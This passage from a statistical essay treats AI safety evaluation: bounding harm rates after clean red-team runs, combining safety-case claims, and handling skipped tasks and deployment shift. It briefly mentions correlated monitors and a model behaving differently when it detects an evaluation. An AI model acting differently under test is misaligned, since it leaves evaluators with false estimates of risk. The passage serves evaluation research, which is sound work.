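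Prices that combine these assessments lose money in every case. They allow a trader to sell the holder a ticket on "A and B" for 0.35 and to buy from the holder a ticket on A for 0.3. The holder is 0.05 out of pocket at the start. If the model has both abilities, the two payouts cancel, and if it lacks A, neither ticket pays. If it has A but not B, the holder also owes 1. The holder therefore loses at least 0.05 whatever the model can do. Assessments incur sure loss when some package of the bets they support loses in every joint outcome:

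λ1(f1 − c1) + … + λk(fk − ck) < 0 in every joint outcome, for some weights that are not negative

By duality, this happens exactly when no distribution fits the assessments. So if the linear program has no solution, the assessments contradict each other, and the weights show which ones conflict.

Walley and colleagues describe ways to repair a contradiction automatically. One reduces the conflicting lower probabilities by the smallest equal amount that makes them consistent. In the example this amount is 0.025, which leaves "A and B" at 0.325 or more and A at 0.325 or less. But the calculation gives no reason to think that both teams were wrong by the same amount. It is better to ask the teams why they disagree and to use the size of the repair only as a measure of how serious the contradiction is.

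Relaxing each assessment slightly, a common precaution against rounding errors, can hide a contradiction. Walley and colleagues constructed six contradictory assessments with harmless-looking values such as 0.49, 0.51 and 1/16. The contradiction disappeared when they relaxed each assessment by a ten-millionth, but not when they relaxed each by a hundred-millionth. They designed the example to be difficult, and their method gave the right answer on more realistic problems.

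Assessments can also be consistent but looser than they need to be. Suppose the assessors keep the first team's five judgements (the three ranges, the range for "A and B" and the bound on C given both) and add that D has a probability of at most 0.2. This bound is consistent with the other judgements, and nobody could exploit the assessments for a certain profit. But the five judgements already imply a ceiling of 0.10 for D, so the assessors are committed to a tighter bound than the one they added. If they had given only the three ranges, the added bound would have been informative, because it would have lowered the ceiling from 0.3 to 0.2.

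Coherence rules out loose bounds of this kind. A set of assessments is coherent if every stated bound is the tightest that the whole set implies. The natural extension of the assessments gives the tightest bounds they imply on any event, including events no one has assessed. For D under the five judgements, it is 0.02 to 0.10. Adding an upper bound of 0.2 on D makes the set incoherent, and lowering that bound to 0.10 restores coherence. Exact probabilities that avoid sure loss are always coherent, so they cannot be loose in this way.

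The lower envelope theorem connects these definitions, which rest on bets, to sets of distributions. In *Exchangeable Lower Previsions*, de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008) state the theorem as follows: lower bounds are coherent if and only if they are the smallest expectations over some set of distributions. If the assessments avoid sure loss, the natural extension is the smallest expectation over the credal set.

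Contradictory assessments must contain an error, but coherent ones can still produce an inaccurate interval. If the assessors misread their tests and "A and B" should have a probability of 0.2, their ceiling of 0.10 on D may be too low, even though every figure follows correctly from the others.

### When the condition may never be met

Conditional assessments can hide a contradiction completely. Suppose one assessor says that a model with A and B has C with probability at least 0.6, and another says that such a model lacks C with probability at least 0.5. The only other assessments are the ranges for A, B and C. The two assessors cannot both be right, because their minimum probabilities add up to more than 1.

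The linear program nevertheless has a solution. Each assessor's statement becomes a constraint on a share of p1 + p2, and both constraints hold if that sum is zero. The software therefore outputs a zero probability that A and B occur together and a probability of exactly 0 for D. This is the most reassuring forecast possible, and it results from a disagreement between the two assessors.

There is no sure loss here, because every bet is void if the model lacks A or B. Walley and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, called avoiding uniform loss. Assessments fail it if some package of bets loses whenever any of the bets goes ahead. They criticise earlier methods for assuming that every condition has a probability above zero, and give algorithms that do not need this assumption. In practice, the algorithms usually require only one linear program.

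Assessors can also avoid the problem by stating a positive lower bound for the condition. In the solved example, "A and B" has a probability of at least 0.04, so the two conflicting statements would leave the program without a solution and expose the disagreement. (Updating an interval on a new test result also involves conditional probabilities, but needs a separate calculation.)

### Seven claims in a safety case

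Developers face the same problem when they combine the parts of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model would not create unacceptable cyber risk. The claim was that if the model enabled a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the model offline within seven days. This depended on three subclaims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and removing the model. Each subclaim and the overall argument also had a side-claim stating the conditions under which it held, for a total of seven components.

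They combined the components in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities, as if the components were independent. The other, the "sum of doubts", subtracts from 1 the probability that each component is false. If every component has probability p, the two methods give:

Multiplication: p^7

Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 7p − 6

To reach 95% confidence overall, each of the seven components needs 99.270% confidence if the confidences are multiplied, or 99.286% if the doubts are added. Barrett and colleagues considered such confidence extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components were only part of a much larger case.

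Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both multiplication and the sum of doubts, but only multiplication needs it. The sum of doubts relies on Boole's upper bound, under which the probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each is false. Adams and Levine proved in 1975 that the uncertainty of a conclusion in any valid deduction cannot exceed the total uncertainty of its premises. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accordingly describes the sum of doubts as requiring "no dependency assumptions". Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, the method for building safety cases that Barrett and colleagues used.

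The sum of doubts therefore gives the lower end of an interval for the conclusion's probability. The upper end is the probability of the least probable component. The table gives the interval for a conclusion that is true exactly when all seven of its components are true.

| Confidence in each component | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
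| 99% | 93% | 93.2% | 99% |
| 95% | 65% | 69.8% | 95% |
| 90% | 30% | 47.8% | 90% |
| 85% | 0% | 32.1% | 85% |

If each of seven components has a 90% probability of being true, the probability that all seven are true can be anywhere from 30% to 90%. It is 30% if no two components are ever false together, because the seven separate 10% chances of failure then add up to 70%. It is 90% if the components are always true or false together. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 48%, and reporting only that figure would hide the range.

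When confidence in each component is very high, multiplying the probabilities gives nearly the same result as subtracting the summed doubts from one, because under independence two components rarely fail together and counting those cases twice makes little difference. Dependence still matters, since components at 99.3% could support a conclusion as probable as 99.3%. A developer who needs 95% overall can guarantee it with components at 99.3%, but components at 95% are enough only if there is evidence that they all hold or all fail together.

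The calculation assumes that the conclusion fails whenever a component does, which is too strict in this case. If monitoring took two days instead of one but the later steps finished early, the developer would still meet the seven-day deadline. If the components are sufficient but not necessary, the lower bound stays the same and the upper bound rises to 100%.

### When shared causes help and when they hurt

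Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, staff and research could affect detection, revision and removal. Evidence can overlap too. According to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), assessors often violate the assumption of independence, for example by taking several metrics from the same dataset or AI model.

When a shared cause makes claims true or false together, they are more likely to all be true than if they were independent. Multiplying their probabilities therefore understates confidence in a safety case that needs every claim to hold. Similarly, if a dangerous capability requires several abilities that tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities understates the danger, as it did in the "Nested" distribution.

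Risk can also be greater than it looks when harm requires every one of several backup safeguards to fail. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for basing deployment decisions on evaluation evidence, Srivastava (2026) considers two safeguards that fail with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.02. Without that assumption, it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so the risk may be five times as high. R-BED uses this interval, known as the Fréchet bounds, unless someone has demonstrated independence. This is a sensible default for safeguards that might share a weakness, such as two monitors built on the same model.

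Dependence matters just as much when two lines of evidence each remove some of the doubts about a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss software that engineers have both tested and checked by static analysis, which examines code without running it. If each method alone gives 49% confidence, the two together give 74% if we assume they are independent. Without that assumption, the combined confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if they address the same doubts, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones.

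Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either multiplication or the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods lower the overall figure whenever someone adds a claim that is at all doubtful, so a more thorough argument can score worse than a sketchy one. Both also ignore the reasons why a set of subclaims supports a conclusion. These are good objections to using the sum of doubts to estimate safety, but it still gives a valid lower bound. Assessments of how the claims are related can raise that bound, just as the judgements about A, B and C narrowed the interval for D.

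Bloomfield and Rushby reanalyse the seven-day example, in which the subclaims about detection, revision and removal originally had confidence levels of 48%, 81% and 56%. If these are unconditional probabilities, the probability that all three subclaims hold is between 0% and 48%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the later figures are already conditional, because the revision subclaim, for example, concerns what happens within five days of detecting an attack. The chain rule then gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 22%, without assuming independence. Assessors can remove this ambiguity by asking how likely staff are to revise the safety case in time once monitoring has detected an attack.

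## Bounds from a limited number of trials

Suppose evaluators send a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the public test set AdvBench, and the model never gives a harmful answer. Kaur (2026) uses AdvBench as an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Three methods give upper limits on harm of 0.57%, 0.38% and 5.5% after such a result. All three calculations are correct, but they bound different quantities and start from different assumptions.

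The bounds apply to the harm rate, the share of requests like those in the test that would draw a harmful answer. A bound on this rate can serve as one assessment in a larger calculation, although the rate itself is neither P(D) nor P(R). Until we introduce correlation below, we assume that the trials are independent and all have the same harm rate. In the methods taken from software reliability, a software failure corresponds to a harmful answer.

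### The exact confidence bound

If the harm rate is p, one trial is clean with probability 1 − p, and all 520 are clean with probability (1 − p)^520. The 95% confidence bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

With any higher rate, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. For a small rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, or 0.58% for 520 trials. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. A clean run of 2,100 trials, about four times as long, lowers the bound to 0.14%.

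As with any confidence interval, the 5% is an error rate of the method, not the probability that this model's harm rate is above 0.57%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for how likely each possible rate seemed before the trials.

### Walley's imprecise beta model

Evaluators who know nothing about the harm rate have no reason to choose one prior over another. Walley's solution was to use a set of priors. His *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) introduced the general version of this model through the problem of predicting the colour of the next marble drawn from a bag of unknown contents.

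Each prior in the set is a beta distribution, which has a mean t and a strength s. Its density at the rate p is proportional to

p^(st − 1) × (1 − p)^(s(1 − t) − 1)

A run with a harmful answers in n trials has probability p^a × (1 − p)^(n − a). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, which adds a to the first exponent and n − a to the second. The result is another beta distribution, with mean

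(a + st) / (n + s)

This mean is the probability that the next answer is harmful. Walley fixes s, the caution parameter, and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the interval runs from 0 to 1 before the first trial. With no harmful answers in 520 trials and s = 2, the mean is 2t/522, and the interval runs from 0 to 2/522, or about 0.38%. The upper end is the frequency of harmful answers that evaluators would have seen if they had run two more trials and both answers had been harmful.

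The forecaster has to choose s, because the trials do not determine it. Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* that if s is close to 0, a single clean trial is enough to conclude that harm almost never happens, while a very large s keeps the interval close to vacuous whatever the trials show. After 520 clean trials, the upper end is 0.19% for s = 1 and 1.9% for s = 10, so the interval means little unless the forecaster states s.

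Walley's figure of 0.38% limits the probability of harm on the next trial, which is an average over the possible rates, while the confidence bound of 0.57% limits the rate itself. Walley's model is therefore not the more optimistic of the two, even though its figure is lower. The same set of priors can also give a limit on the rate, which is the highest 95th percentile among the updated distributions. For s = 1 this limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/520), exactly the confidence bound, and for s = 2 it is 0.91%.

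Evaluators who have tested similar models can narrow the range of t. Walter, Aslett and Coolen (2016), in *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors*, treat the strength as a number of imaginary earlier observations and let it vary too. In one example, engineers expect 70–80% of components to work, with a strength between 1 and 8. If 12 of 16 components work, the formula above gives an interval of 0.73 to 0.77 for the next one. If none works, the interval is 0.04 to 0.27. The wider interval shows that the data contradict the prior opinion, whereas a single prior with mean 0.75 and strength 8 would give 0.25 and look as certain as if the data had agreed with it.

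Scoring errors are a more serious problem. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proves that if the observer can mistake each kind of outcome for the other, however rarely, the model's interval stays at 0 to 1 after any number of observations. This is because the set of priors includes that of someone almost certain that every answer is harmful, who would sooner believe in 520 scoring errors than in one harmless answer. Evaluators of AI models can seldom rule out scoring errors, so the theorem usually applies to them. However, only implausibly extreme priors produce this result. If the scorer rarely misses harm, capping t at 0.99 brings the upper end back to about 0.38%.

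### A doubt counted as a probability

The third method starts from a belief, such as an assessor's reading of the confidence bound as "I am 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.57%", and works out what that belief implies about the next trial. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that confidence in a method and belief in a claim have "radically different meanings", but people often base decisions on either.

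Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, answered this for an expert who has given only a claimed rate y and a doubt x. The probability of failure on the next trial is the average of the possible rates, weighted by the expert's belief in each. The expert has put a weight of 1 − x somewhere between 0 and y, and a weight of x somewhere between y and 1. The average is largest when both weights sit at the top of their ranges, the first at y and the second at 1:

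(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With x = 0.05 and y = 0.0057, this is about 0.055, or 5.5%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, so the worst case would still be 5% even if the assessor lowered the claimed rate to zero.

Bishop and colleagues had in mind the British nuclear regulator's assessment of the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the reactor's protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and the safety case eventually relied on a limit of one in 1,000. Part of the reasoning seemed to be that anyone reasonably confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as true. By the formula, treating the weaker claim as true requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger one.

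However, 5.5% is too pessimistic an estimate after 520 clean trials. It includes a 5% probability that the model fails every time, which even one clean trial rules out.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The remedy is to state the belief before the trials and then update it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of Bishop and colleagues' paper, does this in four steps:

1. The assessor states only those prior beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "95% sure that the rate is at most y".
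2. Every prior that satisfies these beliefs goes into a credal set.
3. Bayes' theorem updates each prior. After n clean trials, it multiplies the weight on each rate p by (1 − p)^n and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The assessor reports the worst value that any of the updated distributions gives for the quantity of interest.

One clean trial rules out a rate of 1. The worst prior therefore puts the assessor's doubt at a rate high enough to raise the average but low enough to remain plausible after the trials. If an assessor was 95% sure before the 520 trials that the rate was at most 0.57%, the worst prior puts the remaining 5% at a rate of about 0.77%. The worst-case probability of harm on the next trial then falls from 5.5% to 0.58%. The 95% has to come from other evidence, such as tests of similar models, because taking it from the confidence bound and then updating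 on the same 520 trials would count them twice.

Bishop and colleagues calculated how the worst case falls for an expert who is initially 95% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 0.05%. In the last column, the expert is also 50% sure that the system has no faults.

| Failure-free trials | Worst-case probability of failure | With a 50% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 5.02% |
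| 1 | 1.33% | 1.31% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.042% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.019% |

The middle column never falls below 0.05%, however long the clean run, because the expert has expressed no belief about rates below that. If the expert also assigned some probability to a rate of exactly zero, the values could fall below 0.05%. Doing so may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system that engineers have formally verified, but it is hard to defend for a language model.

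Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general problem that allows any number of prior beliefs about ranges of the failure rate, and failures among the trials. They found the lowest probability that the software will handle the next m demands without failing. The prior that gives this minimum puts all of each range's probability at a single point, and they give equations for finding the points.

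Salako and Muhammad also measured how much an ordinary prior adds to the evidence. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate, and used the worst prior consistent with those probabilities. For this target and two others that also need 4,602 trials under the uniform prior, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000. The difference comes from the shape of the uniform prior within each range, for which an assessor may have no evidence.

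Their method still needs an exact prior probability for each range. They suggest replacing these probabilities with intervals in future work, which would suit assessors who cannot justify exact figures.

Conservative inference can require less testing than a confidence bound. Zhao and colleagues considered how many miles of driving would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal events per mile than human drivers. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million are enough for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, while one who was only 10% sure needs 476 million. The reduction is justified only to the extent that evidence supports the assessor's 90% confidence.

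### The worst prior depends on the question

The worst prior for one quantity may not be the worst for another. In the running example, the prior that maximises the probability of harm on the next trial puts all its weight on rates of 0.57% and 0.77%. Under this prior, the confidence that the rate is at most 1% is 100%, because the prior puts no weight above 1%. The prior that minimises this confidence puts the doubt just above 1%, which gives a confidence of 99.4%.

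The difference is small here, but the error always makes the result too optimistic, because the worst value is by definition at least as bad as the value from any other prior in the set, including one borrowed from another question. Zhao and colleagues show this error both when a prior chosen for confidence in a bound is used for the expected failure rate and when the reverse is done. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the conservatism of such results as "relative, not absolute".

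Evaluators also need a new calculation when they move from one future trial to many. After 520 trials with no harmful answer, Walley's model with s = 2 puts the probability of a harmful answer on the next trial at no more than 0.38%, but the probability of at least one in the next 520 trials at between 0 and 75%. Evaluators who forecast harm over a period therefore have to state how many requests the AI model will receive.

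### Correlated trials

Trials that resemble one another provide less information than the same number of independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces independent trials with a model that has two unknowns, the failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If that probability is higher than the failure rate, failures cluster, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every trial has the same outcome as the first, so a system with a failure rate of 10% has a 90% chance of passing all 520 trials, or any other number of trials.

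One study examined assessors who allowed a 5% chance that successive trials were positively correlated. As trials without failures accumulated, the assessors' worst-case confidence in a low failure rate rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The same happens for any chance of positive correlation above zero. A system with even a small failure rate should eventually fail if its trials are independent. After a very long run without failures, the better explanation is that something makes all the trials succeed together, such as easy test cases or a scoring procedure that misses failures. Negative correlation had no noticeable effect.

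A second paper by Salako and Zhao, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), found an exception for systems that may have no faults. For these systems, confidence levels off below certainty instead of collapsing. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% chance of positive correlation, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of about 93%. The paper also found that an assessor can be more confident after a few isolated failures than after none, because such failures are evidence against clustering.

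These results are worst cases whose causes evaluators can look for, so they are not a reason to stop testing early. For example, evaluators can check the scoring by inserting answers known to be harmful, and they can vary the requests. Without such checks, another thousand prompts written from the same templates may add almost no information.

A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If the prompts come in families of m with a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same family, the effective sample size is

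n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 520 prompts in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 274, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.1% instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats such figures as approximations and, for a published bound, recommends a model that represents the dependence directly, such as the beta-binomial.

Repeated sampling raises the same problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters most to users.

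### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's main question is how far a clean result can change an opinion. The calculation compares an unacceptable harm rate p with an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean run at the first rate divided by its probability at the second:

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − rp))^n

Multiplying the odds of the unacceptable rate by Λ gives the new odds. For 520 trials and p = 1%, Λ is 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the unacceptable one a probability of 7%. For p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%.

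The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which any single result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. The ceiling differs for evidence of danger and evidence of safety. On a fixed set of prompts, a run with no harmful answers is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so its likelihood ratio is the ceiling for safety. Reformatting or combining the scores cannot raise this ceiling. A stricter definition of harm can raise it, but only because it counts more answers as harmful and so increases p.

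If evaluators want the odds to fall at least to a fraction τ of their former value and can afford N independent trials, the lowest harm rate for which a clean run is enough is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

When r is one half, which means halving the odds, this boundary is 0.27% for 520 trials and 0.0014% for 100,000. Evaluators can calculate it before testing. Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular category of catastrophic harm is below the boundary, because the true rates are largely unknown. If one is, a larger benchmark will not help, and safety has to be shown with another kind of evidence.

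If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds that the model is unsafe are O, then τ can be set to 1 / (L × O). With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ = 0.01, so the odds that the model is unsafe must fall a hundredfold. The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur calculates for several claims, with r = 1/2.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
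|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur argues from these figures that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks go too far. At a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 trials carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with one harmful answer. A model with that rate should produce about five harmful answers in such a run, so a single one is also evidence for the lower rate. Below a rate of about 0.13%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence of danger than a clean run is of safety.

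The same formula covers red-teaming by people or programs that adapt their attacks. Here p and rp are the probabilities that the attack succeeds against an unsafe model and against an acceptable one. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the last. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, the same reduction as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than that. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety.

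### Eight test suites and a reporting template

Kaur applied these calculations to eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers in 520 trials 59% of the time. For StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, the probability is 73%. No suite is large enough to bring this probability below 5%. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to do so, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

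Comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect the difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate. The chance ranged from 15% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59% for SafetyBench, and was 23% for AdvBench. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer who uses one of these suites to report that a new model is safer than the last may therefore have little evidence for it, even if both results are accurate.

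The audit is more informative about sample sizes than about the suites themselves. Kaur took only the number of items from each suite and assumed the harm rates, for which published estimates are scarce. The suites also measure different things. XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both problems and adds that the underlying mathematics dates from 1983. Kaur also notes that the boundary would move under a form of adaptive testing that needs far fewer trials for rare harms. The success probabilities for red-teaming are hard to estimate too. Measuring the first of these probabilities requires a reference model known to have the capability, and the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation.

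Comparing p with a rate r of zero, instead of half of p, would roughly halve the number of trials needed for a given change in the odds.

Kaur turns the analysis into a template that evaluators would complete for each model and category of harm. It asks for:

- the category of harm, the threat it represents and the method of elicitation;
- what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, and the number of responses per prompt;
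- the correlation within families of prompts, the effective sample size, and upper bounds with and without an adjustment for it;
- the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and its chance of detecting it;
- the threshold τ, with the costs and prior odds behind it;
- the success probabilities against unsafe and acceptable models, and the resulting likelihood ratio;
- how closely the prompts match real use, and how results change with rewording and with new kinds of attack;
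- the strongest claim that the result supports, and whether the true rate may lie below the boundary.

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with its exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described the dependence between trials. Developers have the counts when they run the test, so they could publish them without collecting more data.

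## Missing tests, hidden capability and real-world use

More trials of the same kind would lower the 0.57% bound, but they would not show how the model would do on tasks that evaluators never run. Suppose evaluators plan 200 tasks and run 150 of them, and the model solves 12. From these results alone, the share of all 200 tasks that the model can solve could be anywhere from 6% (12 of 200), if it would have failed the other 50, to 31% (62 of 200), if it would have solved them all.

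Economists call this partial identification. The data and the assumptions confine a quantity to a range, and would still do so if the sample grew without limit. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes the method, which he began to develop in 1989. If s is the share solved among the tasks that evaluators ran, and m is the share of tasks with no result, the law of total probability gives

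s × (1 − m) ≤ share solved on all tasks ≤ s × (1 − m) + m

In the example, s is 0.08 and m is 0.25. The interval's two ends are the lower and upper probabilities that the model solves a task picked at random from the 200.

The width of the range is always m. If the evaluators wrote 2,000 tasks, again ran three quarters of them and saw the same success rate, the range would still be 6% to 31%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, stresses that only different and better data, such as data with fewer missing results, can narrow such a range. A different score would move both ends by the same amount, but the upper end can never fall below m, so it would still be 25% if the model had failed all 150 tasks.

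### Assumptions about the missing results

Evaluators can narrow the range by making assumptions about the 50 tasks they skipped. The table lists these assumptions from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption about the 50 skipped tasks | Share solved on all 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 6% to 31% |
| The model would solve at most 16% of them, twice its rate on the others | 6% to 10% |
| They are harder, so it would solve at most 8% of them | 6% to 8% |
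| Evaluators skipped them at random, so it would solve about 8% of them | about 8% |

Manski calls the trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible. The assumption that tasks were skipped at random is easy to defend if the evaluators drew the 150 tasks by lot, but hard to defend if they ran out of money or time, because long tasks take more of both and were probably the ones they dropped.

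In that case the skipped tasks may well be harder. AISI found that agents need more computation for tasks that take a skilled person longer, in both cybersecurity and software engineering. But it also calls human time an imperfect measure of difficulty. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. So a task that takes a person a week, or that last year's model failed, may not be hard for the model under test.

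The existing results cannot settle the matter because, as Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, the data cannot refute an assumption that concerns only the missing outcomes. The evaluators need results from some of the skipped tasks, and even a small random sample can narrow the interval considerably. Suppose they choose ten of the 50 skipped tasks at random and the model fails all ten. They can then say with 95% confidence that it would solve at most 11 of the 50, which lowers the upper end of the interval from 31% to 11.5%.

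Assumptions that connect several sets of results are easier to check. In one of Manski's examples, data with missing outcomes put the survival rates of three doctors' patients at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must lie in every range, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest range does not affect this answer. Evaluators could combine ranges in the same way when several teams test one model on tasks from a common pool. If the teams' ranges did not overlap, and chance could not explain the gap, the assumption of a common rate would be false.

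Many statisticians have found the assumption-free range too wide. William Cochran, who had proposed a similar worst-case treatment of survey non-response with two colleagues in 1954, later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. The complaint is understandable, but the 8% figure is only the model's success rate on the tasks that were convenient to run, and the reader wanted to know about all 200. Manski criticises economists for similarly giving up relevance to get an exact answer.

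### When use differs from the test

Even a complete set of results describes only the conditions of the test. Kaur argues that a clean test alone puts no upper bound on harm in use. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to requests in a certain code, and almost none of the test prompts use that code. The test will very likely be clean, but if nearly all attackers use the code, nearly all their requests will succeed. The test results do not rule out this case, so the upper probability of harm in use is 1 without an assumption linking use to the test.

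Kaur also measured how closely two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary use. The benchmarks' prompts had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to 9,089 real user queries. This gap is a limited concern because the gravest harms would come from deliberate attacks, which an adversarial benchmark might resemble closely. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

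One linking assumption is the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It treats most use as similar to the test and allows the rest to behave in any way at all. If ε is the share of use that may differ, then

P(use) = (1 − ε) × P(test) + ε × R

where R can be any probability distribution. In the worst case every request in the differing share causes harm, so a test bound of p becomes an upper probability of (1 − ε) × p + ε. With a bound of 0.57% and a share of 10%, this is 0.9 × 0.57% + 10%, or about 10.5%. The lower probability is still zero, because the model may be harmless in both shares.

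This is the formula for the skipped tasks, with ε in place of m. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) shows that the interval has width ε if the test probability is exact. Evaluators can count the tasks they skipped, but they have to judge ε. The table shows how much depends on that judgement.

| Share of use that may differ from the test | Upper probability after 520 clean trials | After 2,100 clean trials | After unlimited clean trials |
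|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.57% | 0.14% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 25% | 25.4% | 25.1% | 25% |

Quadrupling the number of trials hardly changes any row but the top one. Once ε exceeds a percent or two, the upper probability is essentially ε, and a developer who wants to lower it should study how people use the model instead of running more prompts. (The calculation takes the 95% confidence bound at face value. Allowing for its error rate would raise the figures.)

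The right value of ε depends on whose use the forecast covers. Suppose 1% of all requests to a model come through tools that evaluators never tested, but this 1% includes half of all attempted attacks. For a forecast of whether the next attempted attack will succeed, ε is 50%. Attackers look for untested routes, so a share calculated from all requests will usually be too low for such a forecast.

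A developer can also bound the harm rate in the differing share. If it can show that this rate is at most ten times the tested bound, the upper probability falls from 10.5% to 0.9 × 0.57% + 0.1 × 5.7%, or about 1.1%. The developer needs separate evidence for the factor of ten, such as a sample of requests from the untested tools.

Forecasts of expected damage need a further assumption. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give the upper expectation under contamination as

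(1 − ε) × average loss in the reference data + ε × largest possible loss

If nothing limits the largest loss, the upper expectation is infinite for any ε above zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using data to learn a region that contains nearly all outcomes. They apply the worst case only inside that region and use a separate assumption to limit losses outside it. They tested the method on problems such as predicting house prices in places the training data did not cover. The method is less helpful for catastrophic harm, where extreme losses matter most and past data include few or no examples of them.

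### Elicitation that stops short

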